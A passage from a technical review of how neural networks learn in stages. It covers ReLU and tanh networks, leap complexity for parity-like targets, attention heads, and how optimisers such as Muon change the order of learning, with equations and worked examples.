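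In this case, the relevant inputs can differ from the raw inputs. Zhang and colleagues' analysis covers networks that first apply any fixed function $z(x)$ to the input, as long as the output is then linear in each layer's weights. Their theorem about the first escape from zero holds with the correlation between $y$ and $z(x)$ in place of $\Sigma_{yx}$. The functions $g_k$ of Nam and colleagues are one choice of $z$.

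The opposing argument is that simplicity comes back in through the choice of $z$. The shared input neuron raised the strength of the rule tenfold without changing the facts to be learned, and supplying the right functions for the bit-counting task raised a correlation from zero to a usable level. A function is easy to learn if the features make it a strong, low-rank map, so the choice of features also determines which functions count as simple.

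Representing the outputs involves a similar choice. By the formula $p\sqrt{nk}$, representing an ending with four output neurons instead of one doubles its strength. Setting the target output to 2 instead of 1 also doubles it. Designers of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, make a related choice when they reduce the weight of very frequent words.

If simplicity means needing few units, it also depends on the architecture. The identity map on 100 inputs takes 100 hidden neurons in a fully connected linear network, but only one kernel in a convolutional network, because the same kernel can copy every position. With a skip connection around the layer, it takes no hidden units.

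In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed nonlinear functions in a transformer with adjustable curves, tuned the curves for one task, then froze them and trained new models from scratch. On tasks such as four-digit addition and nested arithmetic, the new models learned two to three times faster than the standard transformer. Both kinds of model were trained on the same data, so no statistic of the data alone could explain the difference.

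Most of these gains did not carry over to other tasks. Curves shaped for addition helped with the closely related task of adding reversed numbers, but many of the altered models performed worse than the standard transformer on less similar tasks. The gains for English text and computer code were smaller but carried over much better. Teney and colleagues measured how fast models learned whole tasks, not the order in which one model learned the parts of a task, so their evidence on learning order is indirect. Still, it suggests that no single ranking of functions from simple to complex suits every architecture.

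Despite the opposing argument, the theory can be tested when the features are fixed before training, because the mode strengths are then fixed too and an experiment can show that the predicted order is wrong. The argument is a more serious problem for networks that learn their features during training. The relevant correlations change as the features develop, so strengths calculated from the raw data may describe only the first part of learning.

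## Does the order survive in nonlinear networks without attention?

Several kinds of nonlinear network still learn in stages when they start from small weights, but $\Sigma_{yx}$ no longer predicts the order of the stages. A nonlinear neuron can respond to only some of the examples, so each neuron grows according to its own correlation with the output. Nonlinear networks also learn some tasks, such as parity, in which no single input correlates with the output.

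### ReLU neurons follow their own correlations

A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive and returns zero otherwise. The neuron is active on an example when the sum is positive. Take a two-layer network with one output and $n$ training examples, and let neuron $j$ have incoming weights $w_j$ and outgoing weight $a_j$. Then

$$\tau\frac{dw_j}{dt}=a_jc_j,\qquad \tau\frac{da_j}{dt}=w_j\cdot c_j,\qquad c_j=\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{active for}\ j}\left(y_i-f(x_i)\right)x_i,$$

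where $f(x_i)$ is the network's output for example $i$. In a linear network, the sum would include every example, so $c_j$ would be the same for all neurons and would start out equal to $\Sigma_{yx}$. In a ReLU network, $c_j$ depends on which examples activate the neuron.

Theorists have solved these equations for orthogonal inputs, where the dot product of any two examples is zero. Changing a neuron's response to one example then doesn't affect its responses to the others. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) proves that a shallow ReLU network trained on such inputs from small balanced weights fits the positive and negative labels in separate stages. At first the neurons turn towards a few directions while staying close to zero. One group then grows and fits all the labels of one sign, the loss plateaus near a saddle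 point, and another group fits the labels of the other sign.

Each group grows at a rate of $\frac1n\sqrt{\sum y_i^2}$, summed over the labels it fits, so the network first fits the labels of the sign with the larger sum of squares. For four examples with labels 4, 3, −2 and −1, the rates are 1.25 for the positive labels and 0.56 for the negative ones. A linear network would fit all four together, because a single output has only one mode, which has strength 1.37 in this example. The tradeoff from the linear theory still holds within a group, so having four times as many examples with equal labels doubles the growth rate.

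The proof requires at least one neuron that is active on every positively labelled example from the start, and another that is active on every negatively labelled one. With 32 positive examples, only about one random neuron in four billion is active on all of them.

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis et al., 2026) removed this requirement. Its theorem covers widths from roughly $\log n$ to far below $2^{n/2}$. In the limit of tiny starting weights, the network jumps from saddle to saddle and activates one neuron at each jump. A neuron can fit only the examples on which it starts out active and whose labels have the same sign as its outgoing weight. It grows at the rate $\lVert c_j\rVert$, computed only over those of its examples that the network has not yet fitted. The first neuron to reach full size fits all its remaining examples, and the other neurons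 continue from the size they have reached, some now more slowly.

Suppose four orthogonal examples of length 1 have labels 4, 3, 2 and 1, and two neurons have positive outgoing weights. The table shows the procedure's results for two sets of starting weights. Time is in units of $\tau\ln(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the starting size.

| Labels of the examples that activate each neuron | First jump | Second jump |
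|---|---|---|
| A: 4, 3. B: 3, 2, 1 | Fits 4 and 3 at 0.80 | Fits 2 and 1 at 1.25 |
| A: 4, 2. B: 3, 1 | Fits 4 and 2 at 0.89 | Fits 3 and 1 at 1.26 |

Both rows use the same data, but the network learns the example labelled 3 before the one labelled 2 in one row and after it in the other. Predicting the order therefore requires the starting weights as well as the data. In the first row, neuron B also grows during the first plateau. If it started growing from $\epsilon$ only after the first jump, the second jump would come at 2.59.

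Town and colleagues trained six neurons on 64 orthogonal examples, and the loss fell at the times this procedure predicted. They also showed that each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples whose labels match its sign, so nearly all $n$ examples are fitted after about $\log n$ steps. But orthogonality is a strong restriction, because a dataset can't have more orthogonal examples than input dimensions.

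For ReLU networks more generally, Zhang and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of kinks. With one input, the output of a two-layer ReLU network is made of straight line segments, and each neuron adds at most one kink. A network that activates its neurons one at a time therefore moves from functions with few kinks to functions with more, just as a linear network moves from low to higher rank.

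### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

Deep ReLU networks also start near a saddle point at zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies the directions in which the weights can leave it. Along an escape direction, all the weights grow in fixed proportion, at a rate set by the escape speed. In a two-layer linear network, the highest escape speed is the strength of the strongest mode, so escape speed extends mode strength to networks where no single matrix describes the data.

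Bantzis and colleagues proved that along the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers have weight matrices close to rank one. For layer $\ell$, counted from the input, let $r_\ell$ be the share of the squared singular values that does not belong to the largest one. Then

$$r_\ell\le\frac{8c}{\sqrt{\ell}-c}\qquad\text{for }\ell>c^2,$$

where $c$ depends on the data, the loss gradient at zero and the escape speed. The same bound limits how much the ReLU changes the activity of a layer, so deep layers also become nearly linear.

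The bound is loose. Even if $c$ is 1, the bound falls below 100 percent only after layer 81. Experiments suggest that the effect appears much sooner. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST from small weights and found one dominant singular value in every layer after the first escape, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second appeared towards the end of training.

The early layers don't have to be close to rank one. In one counterexample, eight points are evenly spaced on a circle, with labels that alternate between 1 and −1. The best rank-one escape direction of a three-layer network has speed 0.41, but a direction with a rank-two first layer has speed 0.5. In simulations, wider networks found the faster direction more often. The ReLU network escapes even though neither input coordinate is correlated with the label, which means a linear network could learn nothing from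 these points.

The theorem describes only the fastest escape from zero, and nobody has proved that gradient descent always finds it. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that later saddles have increasing bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of values to which a network can compress each input and still compute the output.

### Why tanh networks lose the later saddles

A tanh network with small weights initially behaves like a linear one, so its weights grow along the strongest mode of $\Sigma_{yx}$ until they are nearly rank one. This alignment leads to a saddle point in a linear or ReLU network, but Zhang and colleagues explain why it need not in a tanh network.

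If one neuron's weights are twice another's in a linear or ReLU network, its activity is also twice as large, so a single neuron could replace both, and training keeps their weights in proportion. With tanh, doubling a neuron's input from 1 to 2 raises its activity only from 0.76 to 0.96. The two neurons therefore compute functions that are not proportional, and their gradients are not proportional either. The network can use these differences to keep lowering the loss without first stopping near the best one-neuron solution.

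A tanh network would still reach the saddle point if its neurons had identical weights. But random initialization gives the neurons weights that differ in both size and direction, and early growth aligns only the directions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general, based on an argument and a simulation rather than a proof.

They also give a rule for other activation functions. Near zero, a smooth function is a sum of linear, quadratic and higher-order terms, and the lowest-order term with a nonzero correlation to the output controls the start of learning. For tanh, this is the linear term, unless $\Sigma_{yx}$ is zero.

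### A task with no correlation to learn from

The smallest task of this kind is the parity of two bits. Each input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct output is their product.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y=x_1x_2$ | $y\,x_1$ | $y\,x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| | | Average: | 0 | 0 |

Both entries of $\Sigma_{yx}$ are zero, so the best linear map outputs 0 for every example. A linear network that starts at zero already computes this map.

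A ReLU neuron with equal positive weights on both inputs is active only on the first row. For that neuron, $c_j$ is $(0.25, 0.25)$, with length 0.35, so the neuron can grow. Four neurons, each active on a different row, solve the task exactly. The correlations cancel over the whole dataset but not over the examples that activate any one of these neurons.

A two-layer tanh network can't learn the product $x_1x_2$ unless a constant is added to each neuron's input. Without the constants, the network's output changes sign whenever all the inputs do, but the product stays the same. Adding them gives each neuron a quadratic term, which removes this obstacle.

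### How many inputs the network must find at once

Two-bit parity becomes harder to learn when the two relevant bits are hidden among many irrelevant ones. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) proposed a measure of this difficulty in *SGD learning on neural networks*. They consider a target that depends on only a few of $d$ independent inputs, each 1 or −1. Any such target is a weighted sum of products of inputs, for example $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$.

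Suppose a network learns the products in a target one at a time, and the size of each step is the number of inputs that the product adds to those already found. The leap complexity, or leap, of the target is the size of the largest step, in the order that makes this largest step as small as possible. For $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$, the network can find $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, so the leap is 2. The single product $x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 3.

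Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a fully connected network needs about $d^{\,\text{leap}-1}$ training steps, or about $d$ steps if the leap is 1. Each step uses one new example. The table gives the resulting estimates for three targets, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Target | Leap | Steps | Steps when $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ | 6 | $d^5$ | 10 billion |
| $x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ | 3 | $d^2$ | 10,000 |
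| $x_1+x_1x_2+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ | 1 | $d$ | 100 |

The last target is a staircase, in which each product adds one input to the previous product. It has the longest formula of the three but is the fastest to learn, so judging simplicity by formula length gives the wrong prediction here. A model in the kernel regime does not benefit from the easier terms and needs on the order of $d^6$ examples for every target in the table.

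The staircase helps because, for a product of $k$ inputs, the gradient on the weight from one relevant input is proportional to the product of the neuron's weights on the other $k-1$. Each of these weights starts at about $1/\sqrt d$, so the initial signal is about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$. With 100 inputs and a product of four, this is 0.001. Over $t$ steps, the signal accumulates in proportion to $t$, while noise from individual examples partly averages out and grows only as $\sqrt t$. The signal overtakes the noise after about $d^{k-1}$ steps.

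The signal for a single input $x_1$ does not shrink with $d$, so the neuron soon acquires a large weight on $x_1$. That weight then multiplies the signal for $x_2$ from the term $x_1x_2$, so that signal is no longer small. Each later term becomes learnable in the same way.

Abbe and colleagues illustrated the stages by training a network with 300 neurons and 100 inputs on

$$x_1+x_1\cdots x_5+x_1\cdots x_9+x_1\cdots x_{14}.$$

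The network learned the terms in this order, with plateaus in the loss between them. The leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5, and the waits were roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps. All four terms have the same coefficient and account for the same share of the loss, so a linear network given the products as inputs would have four modes of equal strength and would learn them together. The order here comes from the number of inputs the network has to find at each stage.

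Frequency cannot easily make up for a large leap. Making a task ten times as common can shorten the wait before the network learns it by a factor that does not depend on $d$, but each additional input that the network must find at once multiplies the wait by $d$. The more irrelevant inputs there are, the more common a task must be to make up for a larger leap.

The proofs cover fewer cases than the conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved the sequential search for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and targets built from nested products. They trained the first layer before the second and limited the size of the weights. Their proof shows that smaller leaps take less time to learn only when the step size changes during training and the leaps increase. The conjecture itself excludes some special choices of coefficients, for which learning is known to take longer.

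### Feature complexity against predictive strength

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used parities to compare transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have only fully connected layers. Each feature is a string of bits that indicates a label by whether a fixed half of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The network must learn which half matters. Paren could vary a feature's length separately from its predictivity, the fraction of examples in which it agrees with the label.

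Both models had three layers or blocks and were trained with versions of Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, a lower learning rate and more regularisation, so differences between the models do not come from attention alone.

Given 10,000 training steps, the MLP reliably learned features of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also learned features of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, but it did worse with more data. The table shows its accuracy on an 18-bit feature, where guessing gives 50 percent. In the scaled runs, the number of steps grew in proportion to the number of examples.

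| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test | Scaled steps: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

When trained for a fixed number of steps, the transformer memorised a small training set but could not fit a large one. More steps solved this problem at 18 bits, but at 22 bits the transformer still fitted 240,000 examples less well than 24,000, even with ten times as many steps. Paren suggests that more varied data may make the gradient noisier, but did not test this.

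$\Sigma_{yx}$ is zero for all of these features, so it cannot explain why the longer ones are harder. Leap complexity correctly predicts that they are harder, since an 18-bit feature requires the network to find nine bits at once, but it does not predict the number of steps. A small MLP learned 18-bit features from at most 2.56 million fresh examples, whereas $d^{\,\text{leap}-1}$ gives 11 billion. The conjecture assumes plain gradient descent and a fixed number of relevant inputs as $d$ grows, and Paren's experiments meet neither condition.

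When Paren added noise to the labels, the transformer lost less accuracy than the MLP, but it lost more when the features became longer. Another experiment set predictivity against complexity. Five short features each agreed with the label in 60 percent of examples, and one feature of up to 14 bits always agreed with it. With 8,000 examples, both models fitted the training set almost perfectly but struggled to use the reliable feature once it had 10 or more bits. When the weak features had only two bits each, the models had this difficulty only at 14 bits. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the MLP improved and the transformer often got worse. These accuracies are evidence of which features the models could use after training, but only indirect evidence of the order in which they learned them.

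## Where does the theory fail for attention?

Networks with attention often learn in stages too, and training changes their weights along only a few directions at a time. But the mode strengths of $\Sigma_{yx}$ don't reliably predict those stages. Small differences between heads at the start of training can also cause plateaus, and $\Sigma_{yx}$ may contain no information about which token a head should attend to.

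### What an attention head computes

An attention head works on a sequence of tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. If these lists are the rows of a matrix $X$, the head computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(XW_QW_K^TX^T\right)XW_VW_O^T.$$

The query and key weights, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, give a score to every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the head uses these numbers to take a weighted average of the tokens. The value and output weights, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head passes on from that average. If the query and key weights are zero, all the scores are equal and the head takes a plain average.

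Theorists often remove the softmax from attention and call the result linear attention. The name is misleading because the input appears three times in the formula, so doubling every number in the sequence multiplies the head's output by eight.

### Weight changes of increasing rank

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) gives the best evidence that something like the linear theory applies to attention. It proves a theorem for transformers whose query, key, value and output matrices are diagonal, with gradient flow training only the attention layers. As the size $\alpha$ of the starting weights shrinks to zero, training splits into stages that each last for a time proportional to $\ln(1/\alpha)$. The loss stays on a plateau for most of a stage and then drops. At each drop, at most one head gains rank, and it gains at most one, in either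 its key-query product $W_QW_K^T$ or its value-output product $W_VW_O^T$.

The proof extends the results for diagonal linear networks. Each diagonal entry of a product is itself a product of two weights, $u_i$ and $v_i$. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the loss falls as that entry increases. Then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=g_iv_i,\qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt}=g_iu_i.$$

Near a saddle point, $g_i$ barely changes, so both weights grow exponentially at rate $|g_i|$. Starting from zero, the entry with the largest $|g_i|$ reaches full size first. In a diagonal linear network, the value of $g_i$ at the start is the correlation between feature $i$ and the output, so $|g_i|$ plays the role of mode strength.

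After each drop, the values of $g_i$ change, and the entries that are still small keep the growth they already have. Suppose two entries have $g_i$ values of 1 and 0.5 at the first saddle. In units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, the first becomes active at time 1, when the second is halfway to becoming active on a logarithmic scale. If the first entry's activation raises the second's $g_i$ to 1, the second becomes active at time 1.5 instead of 2.

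The equations also imply that a head can't learn its attention pattern first in this setting. When the value-output product is zero, the head outputs zero whatever its attention scores are, so changing the scores doesn't affect the loss. Every key-query entry therefore has $g_i=0$ at the start, and the first entry to grow must belong to a value-output product.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained all the layers of ordinary transformers with Adam, without these restrictions. They trained vision transformers on three image datasets and GPT-2 on a collection of Wikipedia text, and measured the stable rank of the change in each product since the start of training. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so a matrix with singular values 4 and 2 has a stable rank of 1.25. The stable rank of the changes rose gradually during training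 and stayed low compared with that of the starting weights. Smaller starting weights made the pattern clearer and the final changes lower in rank.

These measurements are of the change in the weights, and the trained weights need not have low rank, because the random starting weights have high rank and training leaves much of them in place. The measurements show how many directions a head has learned, but not which parts of the task those directions represent. They therefore support the idea that learning is incremental, but don't test what determines the order of learning.

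The theorem does not cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The proof requires the weights to settle at each stage, but under cross-entropy they can keep growing. It also requires smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU.

### Learning principal components in context

Theorists can calculate both the order and the timing for in-context regression. This task gives the network a sequence of $N$ example pairs, $(x_1,y_1)$ to $(x_N,y_N)$, followed by a query $x_q$ without its answer. Every $y$ in a sequence equals $Wx$ for the same matrix $W$, but $W$ is different in every sequence, so the network has to infer it from the examples rather than memorise it.

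If the entries of $W$ average zero across sequences, $\Sigma_{yx}$ is zero, because a query input that goes with a positive answer in one sequence goes with a negative answer in another. A linear network would learn nothing from these data, just as it learns nothing from parity.

A linear attention head can multiply each example answer $y_i$ by the similarity between $x_i$ and $x_q$, then add up the results. This gives more weight to the examples that most resemble the query. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solved the training of one such head. Their head has two weight matrices, one for the output and one that combines the query and key weights. Let $v$ be the variance of the inputs along a principal component, and $u$ the product of the two weights for that component. Then

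$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2v^2u\,(1-cu),\qquad c=\frac{(N+1)v+T}{N},$$

where $T$ is the total variance of the inputs. This is again a logistic equation, and $v^2$ takes the place of mode strength. The head learns high-variance components first, and a component with twice the variance takes roughly a quarter of the time.

Suppose the inputs have two components with variances 2 and 1, and each sequence contains 32 examples. Starting from 0.001, the head half-learns the first component at 0.77 τ and the second at 3.39 τ. The loss falls from 1.5 to 0.57 and then to 0.13. It can't reach zero because the head's prediction depends on the input variances, which can only be estimated from a finite set of examples.

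The quantity $v^2$ is the correlation between the head's sum and the correct answer. Along one component, the sum is approximately $v$ times the answer, and the answer has variance $v$, so their average product is $v^2$. If the matrices $W$ varied more along some components than others, this average would also grow with the variance of $W$. The linear theory therefore holds for this head if the raw inputs are replaced by the products of inputs that the head computes.

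Under strong assumptions, Mainali and Teixeira's simulations closely matched their formulas. All the matrices $W$ share the principal components of the inputs, the weights start aligned with those components, and some weights that the task does not need start at zero. When these last weights started small but not zero, training still drove them towards zero.

### Heads that start ahead stay ahead

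With several heads, the starting weights can create stages that have nothing to do with mode strength. Suppose a linear attention head has separate value, key and query weights, all equal to a small number $a$ along the direction it is learning. The gradient on each weight is multiplied by the other two, so

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=sa^2,\qquad a(t)=\frac{1}{1/a(0)-st/\tau}.$$

In a linear network with one hidden layer, the corresponding equation is $\tau\,da/dt=sa$, so all neurons grow at the same percentage rate. In the attention model, a larger head grows at a higher percentage rate, so its lead widens. Zhang and colleagues call this a rich-get-richer process.

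| Two units, starting at 0.001 and 0.0009 | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the larger unit to reach size 1 | 6.9 τ/s | 999 τ/s |
| Size of the smaller unit at that time | 0.9 | 0.009 |

A head that starts 10 percent smaller than another is still close to zero when the larger one has finished growing. If its gradient did not change, it would need another 111 τ/s to reach the same size, and the loss can stay on a plateau in the meantime.

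A three-layer linear network has the same equation for a single mode, but its hidden neurons share the weights of the other layers, whereas each attention head has its own three sets of weights. Zhang and colleagues use this difference to explain why a deep linear network separates modes while linear attention separates heads.

Zhang and colleagues derived the result for a general class of two-layer models in which each unit's output is quadratic in its first-layer weights. If the starting weights are random and of size $\epsilon$, the other units are still of order $\epsilon$ when one unit reaches a size of about 1. The gap between heads does not depend on how similar the strengths are, unlike the gap between modes in a linear network. Zhang and colleagues describe their arguments about training dynamics as heuristic, so this result is less secure than the theorem for linear networks.

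Their simulations support this. A linear network keeps only its first plateau when its modes are equally strong, but a linear attention model with 25 heads still had later plateaus, though they were shorter than with unequal strengths. An earlier study of linear attention had found plateaus at equal strengths but did not explain them.

Adding heads shortened these plateaus, which extra width does not do in a linear network. If the heads' starting sizes are evenly spaced between zero and some maximum, the second largest is 10 percent smaller than the largest with 10 heads, but only 1 percent smaller with 100. By the formula above, the wait between them is about a tenth as long with 100 heads. Adding heads can therefore hide the stages of learning even if the data stay the same.

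Mode strength still influences what the winning head learns. In Zhang and colleagues' equations, the components within a head grow in the same relative way as in a linear network, so the strongest direction eventually dominates if the weights start small enough. With practical starting weights, a weaker direction can dominate by chance. For example, if one direction is 90 percent as strong as another but its component in the head starts twice as large, the two components become equal only after the stronger direction's component has grown about a thousandfold. A wide linear network tends to average out such chance differences over its neurons, whereas in the attention model the outcome depends on a single head.

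If several directions are equally strong, their proportions within a head stay the same while the head grows. The random starting weights then determine which mixture the network learns first, so no statistic of the data can predict it.

### A task that needs the right token

A head must also learn where the relevant information is, and $\Sigma_{yx}$ can give no information about this. In one such task, each example contains $n$ tokens and a cue that names one position at random, and the correct output is a copy of the token at that position. The tokens are independent of one another and of the cue, with mean zero and covariance $C$, so the correlations below are centred.

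The output equals the token at any given position in one example out of $n$ and is unrelated to that token in the others, so its correlation with each position is $C/n$. Its correlation with the cue is zero, because the position gives no information about which token is there.

A linear network trained on these data learns a weight of $1/n$ for every position, so it outputs the average of the tokens and ignores the cue. The average accounts for only $1/n$ of the variance in the output, so with four tokens the network would remove a quarter of the error and then stop improving.

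The smallest case shows what is missing. With two tokens, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a cue $q$ equal to 1 or −1, the correct output is

$$\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+q\,\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}.$$

The first term is the average, which a linear network can compute. The second term multiplies the cue by the difference between the tokens. In terms of leap complexity, this is a staircase whose first step is learning to average.

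Softmax attention can learn both terms, but usually not at the same time. A head with zero key and query weights already averages the tokens, so its value weights can start learning immediately. Suppose each token is a single number with variance 1, and let the head output $m$ times its weighted average. With even attention, $m$ obeys

$$\tau\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{1-m}{n},$$

which has the same form as the single-layer equation and has no initial plateau.

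Let $S_{ij}$ be the score that the head gives to position $j$ when the cue names position $i$. While attention is even, the gradient of the loss $L$ gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_{ij}}=\frac{m}{n^2}\left(\delta_{ij}-\frac1n\right),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Training raises the score of the correct position and lowers the others, but the size of this signal is proportional to $m$. If the value weights start at zero, the key and query weights at first receive no signal at all, just as in the diagonal transformers.

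With four tokens, $m$ is half-learned at 2.8 τ, and the loss falls from 0.5 towards 0.375. The score matrix then has three equal modes of strength 1/16. If the key and query weights start at 0.001, they take about 110 τ to reach size 1. The head therefore averages the tokens for a long time before it begins to select one.

The length of this plateau depends on the starting weights, the number of tokens $n$, and the number of independent components in each token. Doubling $n$ makes the plateau about four times as long, since the signal strength falls as $1/n^2$. More components make the signal stronger. With 16 components of variance 1 instead of a single one, the key and query weights grow 16 times as fast, and averaging and selection would largely overlap.

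The calculation assumes exact averages over unlimited data, so it describes how long training takes. It doesn't cover the possibility that a network trained on a limited set of sequences fails because it has too few examples to detect the cue.

### What carries over from semantic learning

In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland (2025) trained a very small transformer on a counterpart of the canary and salmon example. The training data were 92 sentences such as "robin can fly". Each sentence combines one of eight plants and animals with one of four relations, such as *can* or *has*, and one of 36 endings. The model had to predict the ending from the first two words. It had one attention head, a feedforward network and skip connections.

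They summarised the data in a matrix with a row for each ending and a column for each item, regardless of relation. Each entry is the probability of the ending given the item and the relation it goes with. They calculated the modes of this matrix, then tracked how strongly each appeared in the model's predictions during training.

The linear theory's main predictions held for the seven modes that distinguish the items. Stronger modes appeared earlier, rose more steeply and levelled off higher. The model learned to distinguish plants from animals before trees from flowers, and the pine from the oak last. It also made the kind of temporary error the theory predicts. The pine is the only plant in the data without leaves, and the model's prediction that a pine has leaves rose, then fell as the mode separating the two trees appeared.

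This agreement is notable because the model departed from the theory by using softmax and cross-entropy and by starting with weights that were not especially small. But Jones and McClelland compared the general shape and order of the curves with the theory and did not test whether the formula gives the correct learning times.

The strongest mode behaved differently from the others. It represents how often each ending follows a given relation, regardless of the item. For example, *grow* follows *can* more often than *sing* does. This information passes through only two weight matrices between the relation word and the output, because a skip connection bypasses the attention head, whereas information about the item passes through four. Jones and McClelland attribute the mode's fast rise partly to this shorter path. But because the mode is also the strongest, the experiment can't separate the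 effects of strength and path length.

This mode's initial strength was not close to zero either, because a model that gives every ending the same probability already reproduces part of the mode. Learning the mode reduced the loss from endings that do not fit the relation, such as "robin has fly", to about 5.6, summed over all 92 sentences. The loss from choosing among endings that do fit was still about 188. The total loss could not fall below about 103, because several endings are correct for the same two words.

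More importantly, the head never learned where to attend. It started with equal weight on the item and the relation, and its query and key weights barely changed. When Jones and McClelland fixed the attention weights at one half and removed the feedforward network, the reduced model reproduced the full model's loss curves. The experiment therefore tests the linear theory on a transformer's value and output weights, not on selective attention.

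Each sentence in the task contained only one item, so the model didn't have to select one. Jones and McClelland point out that in a sentence like "The robin in the tree has wings", the query and key weights would have to find the right noun. The copy task suggests that one could not tell from the modes of an item-by-ending matrix when a model learns to do this.

### Correlations with products of inputs

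The theory can recover a measure of strength by correlating the output with products of the inputs. For linear attention with a single output, Zhang and colleagues use $\Sigma_{yZ}$, the average of the output times a matrix $Z(x)$ whose entries are cubic in the input. $\Sigma_{yZ}$ governs the first escape from zero in their model. The quantity $v^2$ in Mainali and Teixeira's equation has the same role.

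For the copy task, the natural choice is the product of each possible cue value with each token. The table compares two-layer linear networks trained on the raw tokens and on these products. Each of the four tokens is a single number with variance 1, and the starting strength is 0.001.

| Inputs to the linear network | Mode strength | Half-learning time | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
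| Four tokens | 0.5 | 6.2 τ | 25% |
| Sixteen products of cue and token | 0.5 | 7.6 τ | 100% |

The network that receives the products learns the whole task in one step, whereas the softmax head, trained on the same examples, first goes through a long stage of averaging. The head's timing depends on how its value, key and query weights combine, which the correlations with the products don't capture.

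With higher-order correlations, the relevant products for attention depend on the architecture as well as the data, unlike mode strength in a linear network. A linear attention head computes one set of products, while softmax corresponds to an infinite series of them, beginning with the plain average. Merging two weight matrices into one, as Mainali and Teixeira do, also changes how fast a head grows, even when the correlations are the same.

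The later stages are harder still to predict. In the two-layer linear network with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, one singular value decomposition gives the whole order in advance. But in the algorithm that Boix-Adserà and colleagues use to define their stages, each new set of gradients depends on the saddle point the network has just reached. Finding that saddle point requires training the already active weights until they settle, so calculating the order involves training a smaller version of the network.

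In a full transformer, heads, feedforward neurons and whole layers can all begin to contribute as training proceeds, and Zhang and colleagues leave open which layers gain units at each step. They conjecture that whether a unit's output is linear or quadratic in its own weights still determines whether training separates directions or units, and their simulations of small deep networks are consistent with this.

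## Does the order depend on the optimiser?

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, and the theory's learning order depends on that proportionality. Developers train large transformers mostly with Adam and, more recently, Muon, which both rescale the gradient before applying it. In linear networks, Muon's rescaling removes the plateaus and can reverse the order in which a network finishes learning its modes.

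### Equal steps along every mode

Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, takes the singular value decomposition of this average, sets every nonzero singular value to 1 and steps in the resulting direction. In practice, Muon approximates this with repeated matrix multiplications, because an exact decomposition at every step would be too slow. If a gradient has singular values 0.04 and 0.01, gradient descent moves four times as far along the first singular direction as along the second, while Muon moves equally far along both.

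Theorists usually study spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon that computes the decomposition exactly and keeps no running average. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) derives how this method trains linear networks when the weights start close to zero and aligned with the modes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) builds on this result and compares the method with ordinary gradient descent.

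In a two-layer network with whitened inputs, gradient descent changes a mode's incoming weight $a$ at a rate proportional to $b(s-ab)$, which produces the plateaus and the strongest-first order. Spectral descent replaces this product with 1 for as long as it is positive:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{db}{dt}=1\quad\text{while } ab<s,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u(t)=\min(t^2,\,s).$$

Every mode grows at the same speed, and its strength determines only where it stops. A mode of strength $s$ stops growing at time $\sqrt s$, so the weakest mode finishes first. The table compares two modes of strengths 4 and 1, with gradient descent starting from a learned strength of 0.001. The two optimisers use different units of time, so times can be compared only within a row.

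| | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, half learned | 1.04 τ | 3.45 τ |
| Gradient descent, 99 percent learned | 1.61 τ | 5.75 τ |
| Spectral descent, half learned | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Spectral descent, fully learned | 2 | 1 |

When gradient descent has learned 99 percent of the stronger mode, it has learned about 2 percent of the weaker one. The loss falls from 8.5 to a plateau near 0.5 and later to zero. Under spectral descent, both modes reach a learned strength of 1 at time 1, which is all of the weaker mode and a quarter of the stronger one. The loss is then 4.5 and still falling, with no plateau.

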